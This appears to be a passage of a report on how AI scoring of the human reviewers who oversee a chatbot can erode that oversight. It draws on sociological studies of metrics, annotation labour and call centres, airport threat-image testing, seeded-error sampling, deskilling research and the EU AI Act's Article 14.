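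The company can't rely on complaints to find out whether a pay score is unfair. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), an AI manager trained on human-defined rules gave workers lower ratings and substantially lower pay than human managers did, but the workers did not feel unfairly treated and stayed motivated. Workers under human managers saw ratings below their own expectations as unfair. If an AI scorer wrongly marks down the reviewers who catch its mistakes, it could therefore cut their pay for months without anyone objecting.

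If the company uses scores for both coaching and pay, it should keep the coaching records away from whoever sets pay. A promise that managers will ignore them is unlikely to be enough. The workers in Almog's experiment knew that the specialist had been told to consider only accuracy, and they still changed their answers because of what else the specialist could see.

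## Anticipate how the workplace reorganises around the score

Other people in the company also respond to reviewers' scores. Once the company reports a monthly average for every team, team leaders have a reason to coach reviewers to raise it, recruiters have a reason to hire people likely to score well, and whoever writes the rules has a reason to drop the ones that keep the average low. Experiments on individual reviewers can't detect these changes, because the experimenter holds the rules, the staff and the task fixed. Sociologists and anthropologists have studied such changes for decades, though mostly in universities, on labour platforms and in call centres, and mostly through interviews and documents.

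### Why people police themselves

Much of this research draws on *Discipline and Punish* (1975), in which the French philosopher Michel Foucault traced how prisons, armies, schools and factories came to rely on watching and grading people more than on force. Foucault's best-known example is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A ring of cells surrounds a central tower. A guard in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see the guard. Since they never know when someone is watching, they have to behave as if someone always is.

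Foucault thought that observation worked together with comparison. Institutions compare each person with a norm and give small rewards and penalties according to how far the person falls short. Examinations combine the two, as when a school or hospital examines people one at a time and keeps a file of each person's results. People under these arrangements start to apply the norm to themselves, so nobody has to keep enforcing it.

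Each step has a counterpart in the reviewer pool. Before the company bought the scorer, a supervisor might have reread 2 of every 100 verdicts, so reviewers knew someone could be checking but usually wasn't. The scorer reads every verdict, and reviewers can't know which ones a manager will ask about. The team average is the norm. A reviewer who scores 81% in a team that averages 88% learns they are below standard, although nobody has shown any of their verdicts was wrong. The scores also stay on file, so a dip in March can come up in a pay discussion in December. Before flagging a faintly patronising reply, a reviewer may start to wonder how the flag will look on that record.

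Incentives alone could explain why the reviewer then passes the reply. But if Foucault is right, people who have adopted a norm as their own should keep applying it after the rewards stop. The company could test this by suspending scores for a random group of reviewers for two months and checking their verdicts on replies that the scorer gets wrong. If the verdicts return to what they were before scoring began, the reviewers were probably conforming for the reward. If they stay close to the scorer's, the reviewers may have come to believe in its standard or formed a habit. Foucault's evidence was historical, so it doesn't show how large or common the effect is.

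### When the number becomes the goal

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from studying government programmes. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve, which detectives could raise by offering a captured burglar lenient treatment for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. A team leader could similarly raise a quality score by passing the difficult tone cases to another team.

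The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern studied audits of British universities at first hand. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she argued that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. She also observed that inspectors of teaching examined a university's arrangements for educating students more than the education itself. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), she added that the audits appeared to test academics' performance, but everyone involved knew that they tested how easy the academics were to audit.

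Michael Power, a British accounting professor, described the general pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own checks on the work. The organisation then makes itself auditable by setting up procedures that produce the right records. Power also suggested that government by metrics would soon end, which Newfield (2015), in *The Limits of the Numerical*, calls the only false note in the book.

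Suppose a regulator asks the company whether people really oversee its chatbot. The company can show that every reviewer completed the training, that each reply stayed open for at least 30 seconds and that reviewers agreed with the scorer 95% of the time. All three figures could be accurate even if the reviewers missed half the violations. The company may also take hours away from the expert panel's count of missed violations to gather these figures, because the count is expensive and might make the company look bad.

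### How law schools changed to suit a ranking

The most detailed study of how a score changes institutions concerns American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. The ranking formula has included reputation surveys, new students' test scores and the share of graduates with jobs. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, other administrators and professors about how the rankings had affected their schools. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), they identified two mechanisms behind these effects.

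One effect of ranking schools is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. Two schools may differ so little that their order is close to chance, but the ranking can then create a real difference between them. Applicants with high test scores prefer the higher-ranked school, so its students have better scores the following year. People who fill in the reputation survey know little about most schools and may judge them partly by their previous rank.

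The other mechanism is *commensuration*, or turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. A law school that trains public defenders for its region and one that trains corporate lawyers are ranked on the same list, a few places apart. Schools then find it harder to justify spending on anything the formula omits.

Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into marketing aimed at the people who filled in the survey. Careers staff spent more time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs. Some schools gamed the formula outright by hiring their own unemployed graduates for short periods, or by placing applicants with weak scores in part-time programmes whose students the ranking did not count at the time.

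Organisations often satisfy an outside demand on paper and carry on as before. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) uses Foucault's work to explain why law schools couldn't do this with rankings. Administrators worried about the next ranking all year and started to judge their own schools by it. Trying to improve their rank or fight the ranking made them more preoccupied with it, since both required close attention to the formula.

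If a manager stops assigning medical advice to a reviewer with a slightly low score, the reviewer gets less practice at it and may become as weak as the score implied. A single score also hides what each person is good at. Two reviewers could both score 88% even if one spots disguised dosage suggestions but is careless about prices, and the other does the reverse.

Law schools, however, compete publicly for applicants, and their staff can change several of the figures in the formula, whereas reviewers have a private score and fewer ways to influence it. The pressures that Espeland and Sauder describe probably apply less to individual reviewers than to a contractor that supplies reviewers to several AI developers and wins business by advertising its quality figures.

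### Annotators who learn what the client wants

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) describes contractors of that kind. *Dispositif* is Foucault's term for an arrangement of rules, habits, tools and ways of talking that exercises power without any one person having to apply it. Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada studied people who produce and label machine-learning data on three platforms operating in Venezuela and at an Argentine company they call Alamo. They analysed 210 instruction documents, interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients, watched people work and did some of the tasks themselves.

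In these workplaces, "accuracy" meant agreement with the client. In one task, workers had to find hateful posts. One worker, Gonzalo, said that the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader would, and that the client marked work as wrong when it differed from the client's own view. A machine-learning engineer on the client side similarly described noise in the data as whatever doesn't fit the guidelines.

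Software on the platforms checked workers in three ways. It repeated items later to see whether workers gave the same answer, compared some of their labels with labels it already held, and compared their answers with those of other workers, treating the most common answer as correct. Workers who did badly could lose access to a task or to their whole account, along with any earnings they hadn't yet withdrawn. In response, some workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish. The guides translated the instructions, which were often available only in English, and helped workers give the same answer as the majority.

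Workers had few ways to disagree. The labels came from a fixed menu that platform workers couldn't add to. One worker said that people who asked questions in a platform's official chat channel got banned. At Alamo, objections went through team leaders and managers and rarely reached the client. New projects began with a meeting for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", where the team made sure everyone thought the same way. Alamo also sent clients monthly reports full of metrics. Its quality staff said some clients insisted on getting these reports but never looked at them, which is close to what Power described.

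Some of this alignment is necessary. Annotators need a shared definition of "police car" before anyone can train a car to recognise one. A manager at a Bulgarian labelling company said that most problems came from misunderstood requirements, not laziness. Following instructions does harm when they are wrong or incomplete. The instructions for one road-scene task at first covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench, but not people lying there. Until the client added a label for them, a worker who noticed the gap could not record it in the labels themselves.

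The study also can't separate self-discipline from financial need. Venezuelan workers earned an average of about $20 a week from the platforms, when by their account the national minimum wage was about $1 a month. One worker with diabetes depended on a platform to pay for insulin. People in that position may follow instructions they consider absurd without adopting the client's view. The researchers found many participants through online workers' groups, so their sample probably also included more people who shared guides than a random sample would have.

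### When workers can't see the standard

Foucault's account assumes that people know the norm well enough to apply it to themselves. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) studies freelancers who didn't know the norm that well. Over more than three years, Rahman interviewed users of a labour platform, collected its records and took part as a registered user. The platform originally used a five-star rating, but nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the ratings were of little use for choosing whom to hire. The platform replaced them with a score from an algorithm whose criteria it did not disclose.

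Freelancers then saw their scores rise, fall or stay the same at the end of a project without knowing why. In a summary for Marxist Sociology Blog, *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman reports that even the most successful freelancers couldn't work it out, and that the platform offered no appeal. Some experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Their reactions depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had fallen. Those who relied on it and had lost points tried to take clients elsewhere, at the risk of suspension. Those who didn't rely on it looked for other sources of work.

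If reviewers react similarly to an unexplained fall in their scores, those who need the job may experiment, perhaps flagging more one month and less the next. This would make their criterion erratic without improving their sensitivity. Reviewers with other options may leave, and they could well include the company's best. Rahman (2024), in *Inside the Invisible Cage*, adds that employers can change the rules behind an algorithm without notice or explanation. The company might do this by accident if its supplier updates the model behind the scorer, which would shift the standard without anyone rewriting a rule.

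Call centres already score people with AI on a large scale. Elisa Pannini and Chiara Benassi surveyed more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain in November 2025, and also interviewed union representatives across eight call centres. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance face constant voice recording. Sentiment analysis software typically then assesses the feeling expressed in the recorded conversations. Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of calls, but the software can process every call.

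Union representatives said that sentiment scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. For an agent who earns £2,000 a month, including £200 of variable pay, that would be £80, or 4% of the total. Some workers reported unexplained falls in their scores. Managers and suppliers typically assured staff that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone, and feared that it marked down certain accents or neurodivergent staff.

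Some call centres let workers ask a manager to review a call that the software had scored badly, while others made this difficult. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge its scores and a manager could correct them. This finding concerns perceived fairness and doesn't show whether the corrected scores were more accurate. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked, so some of their reviews may have added little. In many workplaces, management consulted staff representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

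### What this theory predicts about the company

Psychological experiments predict that reviewers will shift their judgments towards the views of their scorer when they know those views. The sociological work predicts changes in the company that could happen even if no reviewer's judgments shifted.

*People will rewrite the guidelines to suit the scorer.* Suppose the panel finds 50 replies containing medical advice, 15 of them phrased as questions. The scorer catches 33 of the 35 direct statements but none of the questions, a catch rate of 66%. The questions also cause most of the disagreements between reviewers and the scorer, so the company limits the rule to direct statements and calls the change a clarification. The scorer's catch rate rises to 94%, and fewer reviewers lose marks. Customers still receive the 15 replies phrased as questions, but those replies no longer count as violations.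 If the panel relabels the reference set under the new rule, the set won't reveal the problem.

The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Law schools changed what they did to suit a formula, but they couldn't rewrite the definition of a good lawyer. The clients that Miceli and Posada studied did rewrite their instructions, but apparently to fill gaps and cover new kinds of material rather than to suit an automated checker.

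*Hiring will favour people who resemble the scorer.* Suppose the company tests applicants on 20 replies and passes those who match the scorer's verdict on at least 18. Half the applicants make errors unrelated to the scorer's, and the other half share its blind spots. Both groups are right 90% of the time, but, as in the earlier calculation, the first group agrees with the scorer on 78% of replies and the second on 95%. About 15% of the first group will pass the test, compared with 92% of the second, so roughly 86% of the people the company hires will share the scorer's blind spots.

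Scores can affect whom an organisation selects, as the law school ranking affected whom schools admitted. Recruitment can also change how freely people object. A project manager at Alamo said the company preferred not to hire candidates who could find an opportunity elsewhere, because its mission was to employ people other firms wouldn't. But such employees also have more to lose by complaining.

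*Disagreement will disappear from the records.* Reviewers may still disagree with the scorer, but discuss difficult replies in a private chat and settle on the verdict most likely to score well. The company's records then appear to show several people independently reaching the same conclusion. This prediction has the best support, because Miceli and Posada documented both the shared guides and the obstacles to objecting. Even when the agreed verdict is correct, the company loses information, because it uses disagreements to find unclear rules and weaknesses in the scorer.

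### What counts against it

Long before AI scoring, researchers argued about how well Foucault's prison describes a scored workplace. In *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone* (1998), Sue Fernie and David Metcalf compared call centres to an electronic panopticon, because computers could time and record everything an operator did. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain replied in *An Assembly Line in the Head* (1999) that this exaggerated managers' control and left out workers' resistance, including through unions. They accepted that the work was intense and closely monitored, but disputed that monitoring had made workers docile.

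Later studies further support their objection. Alamo's workers organised and won fixed salaries with benefits, and Venezuelan annotators warned one another about faulty tasks. Rahman's freelancers took business off the platform. Still, resisting an employer doesn't necessarily protect the quality of judgment. The annotators' guides made people less vulnerable to bans, partly by helping them copy the majority. A warning about a faulty task is more useful for oversight, but only if someone passes it on to the client.

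Resistance also makes the theory hard to test, because Sauder and Espeland treat resistance as one of the ways rankings take hold. If obeying a score and fighting it both count as signs of its power, no interview could contradict the theory. The predictions about guidelines, hiring and records are more useful because they could turn out to be false. If a company scored reviewers for two years, kept its rules stable, hired people who often contradicted the scorer and logged as many objections as it did at the start, that would be good evidence against the theory in that workplace.

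Interviews can't measure accuracy either. Workers can describe what they fear and how they choose their answers, but they may be wrong about why a score fell. Nobody in these studies compared their labels with independently established answers. Miceli and Posada's work shows that people had strong reasons to give the client's answer, but not how often that answer was worse than their own. To find that out, a company needs the panel's verdicts as well as the interviews.

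Measurement can also remove a bias that people had failed to notice or correct. University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) describes a study of South Korea's professional baseball league, which found that automated ball and strike calls curbed favouritism towards star hitters. The machine replaced the umpire's call in that league, so the result shows the benefit of replacing human judgment but is weak evidence about people whom a machine scores. Favouritism towards star batters also shrank in the American league, where umpires still make the first call. However, baseball has a precise strike zone. If a scorer favours polite customers or standard English, pulling reviewers towards its scores would spread that bias.

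### Signs an assessor could look for

Someone assessing the company from outside should read the history of its rules and recruitment tests, and talk to reviewers without their managers present. They should also talk to people who have recently left, who have less reason to be careful about what they say. Each sign that the workplace has reorganised around the score also has an innocent explanation, so the assessor needs a way to tell which explanation is right.

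| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The company narrows a rule soon after scores under it fall | The old rule was unclear | Have the panel judge recent replies under both versions, and look at the harm done by those that only the old one forbids |
| New reviewers agree with the scorer much more than those who left | The new reviewers know the rules better | Compare the two groups' past verdicts on replies the scorer got wrong |
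| Appeals and comments dry up as scores rise | Reviewers and the scorer have both improved | Ask reviewers to judge some disputed replies separately, with no score attached |
| Notes from team meetings discuss which verdict will score well | The team is using the scorer to explain a rule | See whether the notes give a reason from the rule, and whether anyone ever concludes that the scorer is wrong |
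| Reports cover agreement, speed and training but not missed violations | Another team keeps that count | Ask for the latest count and what the company changed because of it |

The assessor can also ask managers for the last three times a reviewer's objection changed a rule, a scorer's verdict or the chatbot itself. If they give dates and names, the assessor can check the records. If they can't name a single case from a year in which reviewers judged tens of thousands of replies, the assessor should find out whether reviewers had nothing to object to or had given up objecting.

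## Keep checking whether oversight has got worse

An assessor's visit shows how the reviewer pool works at the time. Reviewers' habits can change afterwards, so the company also needs continuous checks. The monthly quality score can't show whether reviewers still notice when the AI is wrong.

### What to run every month

The main tool is the *seeded test case*, a reply whose correct verdict is known and which the company places unannounced in a reviewer's normal work. A reviewer with a good assistant can catch most seeded violations by copying it, so some test cases have to be replies the assistant gets wrong, including both violations it passes and clean replies it flags.

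Waiting for these errors to occur naturally would take too long. If 5% of replies break a rule and the assistant passes one violation in ten, reviewers meet about 5 such errors in every 1,000 replies, and nobody knows which 5 unless the expert panel reads all 1,000. It would be better to reuse the assistant's past mistakes. Once the panel has confirmed a mistake, the company can show that reply, with the assistant's original suggestion, to a reviewer who hasn't seen it. The company should keep these seeded replies away from customers and out of training data, and tell reviewers that their work includes some, but not which ones.

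Reviewers should also do a random share of their ordinary work without the assistant, perhaps one reply in twenty. If a review takes four minutes without the assistant and three with it, this adds less than 2% to the total time. Comparing the unaided work from quarter to quarter shows whether reviewers can still judge replies on their own.

As with the reference set, people outside the scoring scheme have to settle the answers.

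Finally, the company should count separately the violations reviewers pass, the clean replies they flag and their disagreements with the AI. It should split the disagreements by whether the panel found the AI right or wrong, because a serious decline may not show in the total.

| Per 1,000 replies | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers contradict the AI where it is wrong (100 replies) | 70 | 40 |
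| Reviewers contradict the AI where it is right (900 replies) | 45 | 75 |
| All disagreements | 115 | 115 |

In this example, reviewers disagree with the AI exactly as often as before, but the number of AI errors they let through has doubled from 30 to 60.

### What airports learned from fictional bombs

For many years, airports have tested screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Messages tell screeners when they failed to respond to a test image in time, when they caught one, and when an alarm they raised did not concern a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the software makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and measures their performance. Many countries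 require the software, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

Real threats are rare, and that in itself makes people more likely to miss them. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms and declare images clear more quickly. This looks like a change in criterion, and *XRIndex*, which describes a test for recruiting screeners, likewise concludes that rarity affects the criterion but not sensitivity. However, eye-tracking studies found that people looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. Some of the measured reluctance to flag images may therefore be a failure to look at everything in them.

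The reviewer pool could run into this problem if the company improves the chatbot until only 1% of replies break a rule instead of 5%. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of the remaining violations, even though nobody has lost any skill. They may also catch a smaller share of the assistant's mistakes as the assistant improves. Seeding counteracts this by making errors more common, but the measured catch rate is then the rate for work that includes seeded errors. If the company halves its seeding, the rate may fall for that reason alone, so the company should keep the share of seeded cases constant.

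The evidence that threat projection improves detection is less direct. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* infers that it could, from research showing that feedback improves motivation and that motivation improves performance.

Test images are also less useful if people can recognise them as tests. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) sets the standard that screeners should not be able to find a fictional threat just by noticing visual flaws from the projection. But screeners in the study of realism judged that 24% of a representative sample of projected images contained such flaws and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, that artificial-looking images could undermine the method.

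Tests that reviewers can recognise inflate their scores. A reviewer who recognises a quarter of the tests and catches the error in all of those, but in only 60% of the rest, will appear to catch 70% of errors. Reviewers in the pool might recognise a seeded reply because it quotes last year's price, or because a person wrote its "AI" suggestion and it doesn't read like the assistant's. The company can ask a few reviewers to guess which of 100 replies are seeded, and replace the tests they identify more often than chance would predict.

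Tests also become less effective, because reviewers who discuss them can recognize the ones that are reused. One specification for airports sets a minimum of 1,000 images and 250 threat objects, with at least 100 images replaced every year.

A projected threat can only show whether a screener caught it or missed it. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes four outcomes, and two of them, the false alarm and the correct all-clear, require a bag with no threat. An airport that counted only projected threats would give a perfect score to a screener who raised the alarm on every bag. The company therefore has to seed clean replies as well as violations.

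The airport precedent is also limited because projecting a threat into a bag tests whether the screener can find it, not whether the screener would contradict a machine that had wrongly cleared the bag. Seeding the assistant's own mistakes is the company's addition, so the airport research can't show how well it works.

### How many seeded errors the company needs

Suppose reviewers used to catch 80% of the assistant's errors, and the company wants to know if that falls to 70%. The number of seeded errors it needs in each period is approximately:

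n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the earlier and later catch rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For catch rates of 0.80 and 0.70, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

| Fall in the share of AI errors caught | Seeded errors needed in each period |
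|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |

Reviewers can check 290 replies with seeded errors in only about 19 hours, at four minutes each. The panel needs longer to find and confirm the errors, and the company needs 290 for every rule it wants to track separately. It should divide the confirmed errors at random between the periods. Otherwise, a harder batch in the later period could look like a decline in the reviewers' judgment.

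Showing each error to several reviewers saves the panel work, but the judgments are no longer independent, because some errors fool nearly everyone. If *m* reviewers judge each error and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments. With five reviewers and a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 406 judgments instead of 290, but only 82 different errors.

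### What a small pool can still learn

A company that can seed only 20 errors a month in a pool would need over a year to collect 290, but it can still use a simple alarm. If reviewers normally catch 80%, the company could investigate whenever they catch 12 or fewer of the 20.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Chance of at least one alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 3% | 32% |
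| 70% | 23% | 95% |
| 50% | 87% | Nearly certain |

A collapse in oversight shows up almost at once, and a smaller decline usually shows up within the year. But even if oversight hasn't changed, the company has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm over twelve months. So it should respond to an alarm by seeding a larger batch of errors before it retrains anyone.

A large baseline helps too. If the company tested reviewers on 1,000 AI errors at the start, it needs only about 190 later ones to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share they catch. The later errors have to be as hard to catch as the first ones, and reviewers have to see them under the same conditions.

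Reviewers who catch all 20 errors in a month could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Samples this small are more useful for finding out why reviewers miss errors. The company can go through each miss with the reviewer and ask whether they opened the price list, misread the rule, or saw the problem and let it pass.

Judging individual reviewers requires much more caution. Research on assessing individual screeners with projected threats strongly recommends using aggregated data. A reviewer who sees 5 seeded errors a month sees 60 in a year, and an 80% catch rate on those 60 is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

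### Do people lose the skill itself?

The best-known evidence of lost skill is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of procedures in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

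Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were still 31% lower in the later period. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists.

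Other details weaken the case. The study had no comparison centres without AI over the same months, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The average number of growths per procedure fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced growths hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues note that the design is open to selection bias and confounding.

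Later studies have been more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that detection in procedures without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and an editorial on their work is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In 2026, the Norwegian trial also found no significant change after the AI was removed. Together, the colonoscopy studies don't establish that AI makes endoscopists worse. Even if the fall in detection in the Polish study was real, the endoscopists may still have been able to search well but searched less carefully on days without AI.

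Baseball provides stronger evidence. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied umpires in professional leagues that gave them robot assistance with ball and strike calls and later took it away. The umpires became more accurate with the robot, but without it their accuracy fell substantially below its original level. Umpires who had used it longer declined more, and those who had used it for a full season had not fully recovered by the end of the next one. Highly skilled and inexperienced umpires both declined a lot.

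Cho also studied umpires after the pandemic cancelled a season and concluded that lack of practice could not be the only cause of their decline. The umpires also got worse at judging whether a runner was safe at a base, which suggests that the harm can spread to related judgments.

In the 2026 challenge system, by contrast, umpires make every call before the machine can correct it, and the consistency that Lee and colleagues measured stayed close to its earlier trend. People may lose skill when a machine gives them the answer, but not when it checks an answer they have already given. This is only a hypothesis, since the two studies cover different leagues and use different measures, but it is another reason to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the assistant's.

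*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need recurrent training to keep their detection rates high, and that international regulations require it. The reviewers' unaided work can also serve as practice if they later see the panel's answers. Cho's results suggest that a little practice may not fully protect their skills, and that those skills may not recover quickly if the company has to switch the assistant off.

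### Find the cause before choosing the remedy

The catch rate can fall for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The first thing to check is how the rate of false flags changed. For example, reviewers might originally catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of clean replies.

| | Violations caught | Clean replies flagged | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
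| Originally | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Reviewers want more evidence | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | +0.54 |
| Reviewers tell cases apart less well | 70% | 15% | 1.56 | +0.26 |

The catch rate falls by ten points in both cases. In the first, the reviewers can tell violations from clean replies as well as before, and the company needs to persuade them to flag more readily. In the second, flagging more readily could bring the catch rate back to 80%, but reviewers would then wrongly flag about 24% of clean replies, up from 10% originally.

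If sensitivity has fallen, the company can find out under which conditions it falls by comparing work done with and without the assistant, each with and without a score. It has to tell reviewers beforehand which replies won't count towards their score, and they have to believe it. Errors that appear only when the assistant is on suggest automation bias. If they appear only when the work is scored, reviewers are probably conforming. Poor work in all four conditions could mean lost skill, but also harder replies or less effort. An announced test, using cases as hard as those in the baseline, helps to distinguish these causes.

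| What the checks show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer violations but also wrongly flag fewer clean replies | Moved criterion | Restate how much evidence a flag needs, and check whether corrections, blame or extra work discourage flagging |
| Sensitivity falls only when reviewers see the assistant's verdict | Lower sensitivity through automation bias or anchoring | Show evidence without a verdict, or collect the reviewer's verdict first |
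| Reviewers repeat the scorer's errors only when the work counts towards their score | Conformity | Score against the panel's answers, and stop paying for agreement with the AI |
| Sensitivity falls in unaided, unscored work and in an announced test | Lost skill | Retrain reviewers with the panel's reasons, and give them more unaided work |
| Unaided work gets worse, but results on the announced test hold up | Less effort or attention | Look at workload and pace, and consider seeding more errors |

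Oversight can get worse for two reasons at once. For example, a reviewer who has copied the assistant for a year may have both automation bias and weaker skills. The company should therefore try one remedy at a time and repeat the checks after each.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for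 policing and border control.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left this wording unchanged but delayed its application. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

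Awareness of automation bias is a weaker standard than good judgment. In the flight experiments, training people about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other, so a company could make its reviewers aware of the risk and they could still miss what the assistant misses. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish this. A record of how many seeded AI errors reviewers caught, and how that changed over time, would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

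An ordinary customer-service chatbot probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but the AI that scores its overseers may be, because Annex III includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The company could therefore have to provide human oversight of the scoring AI.
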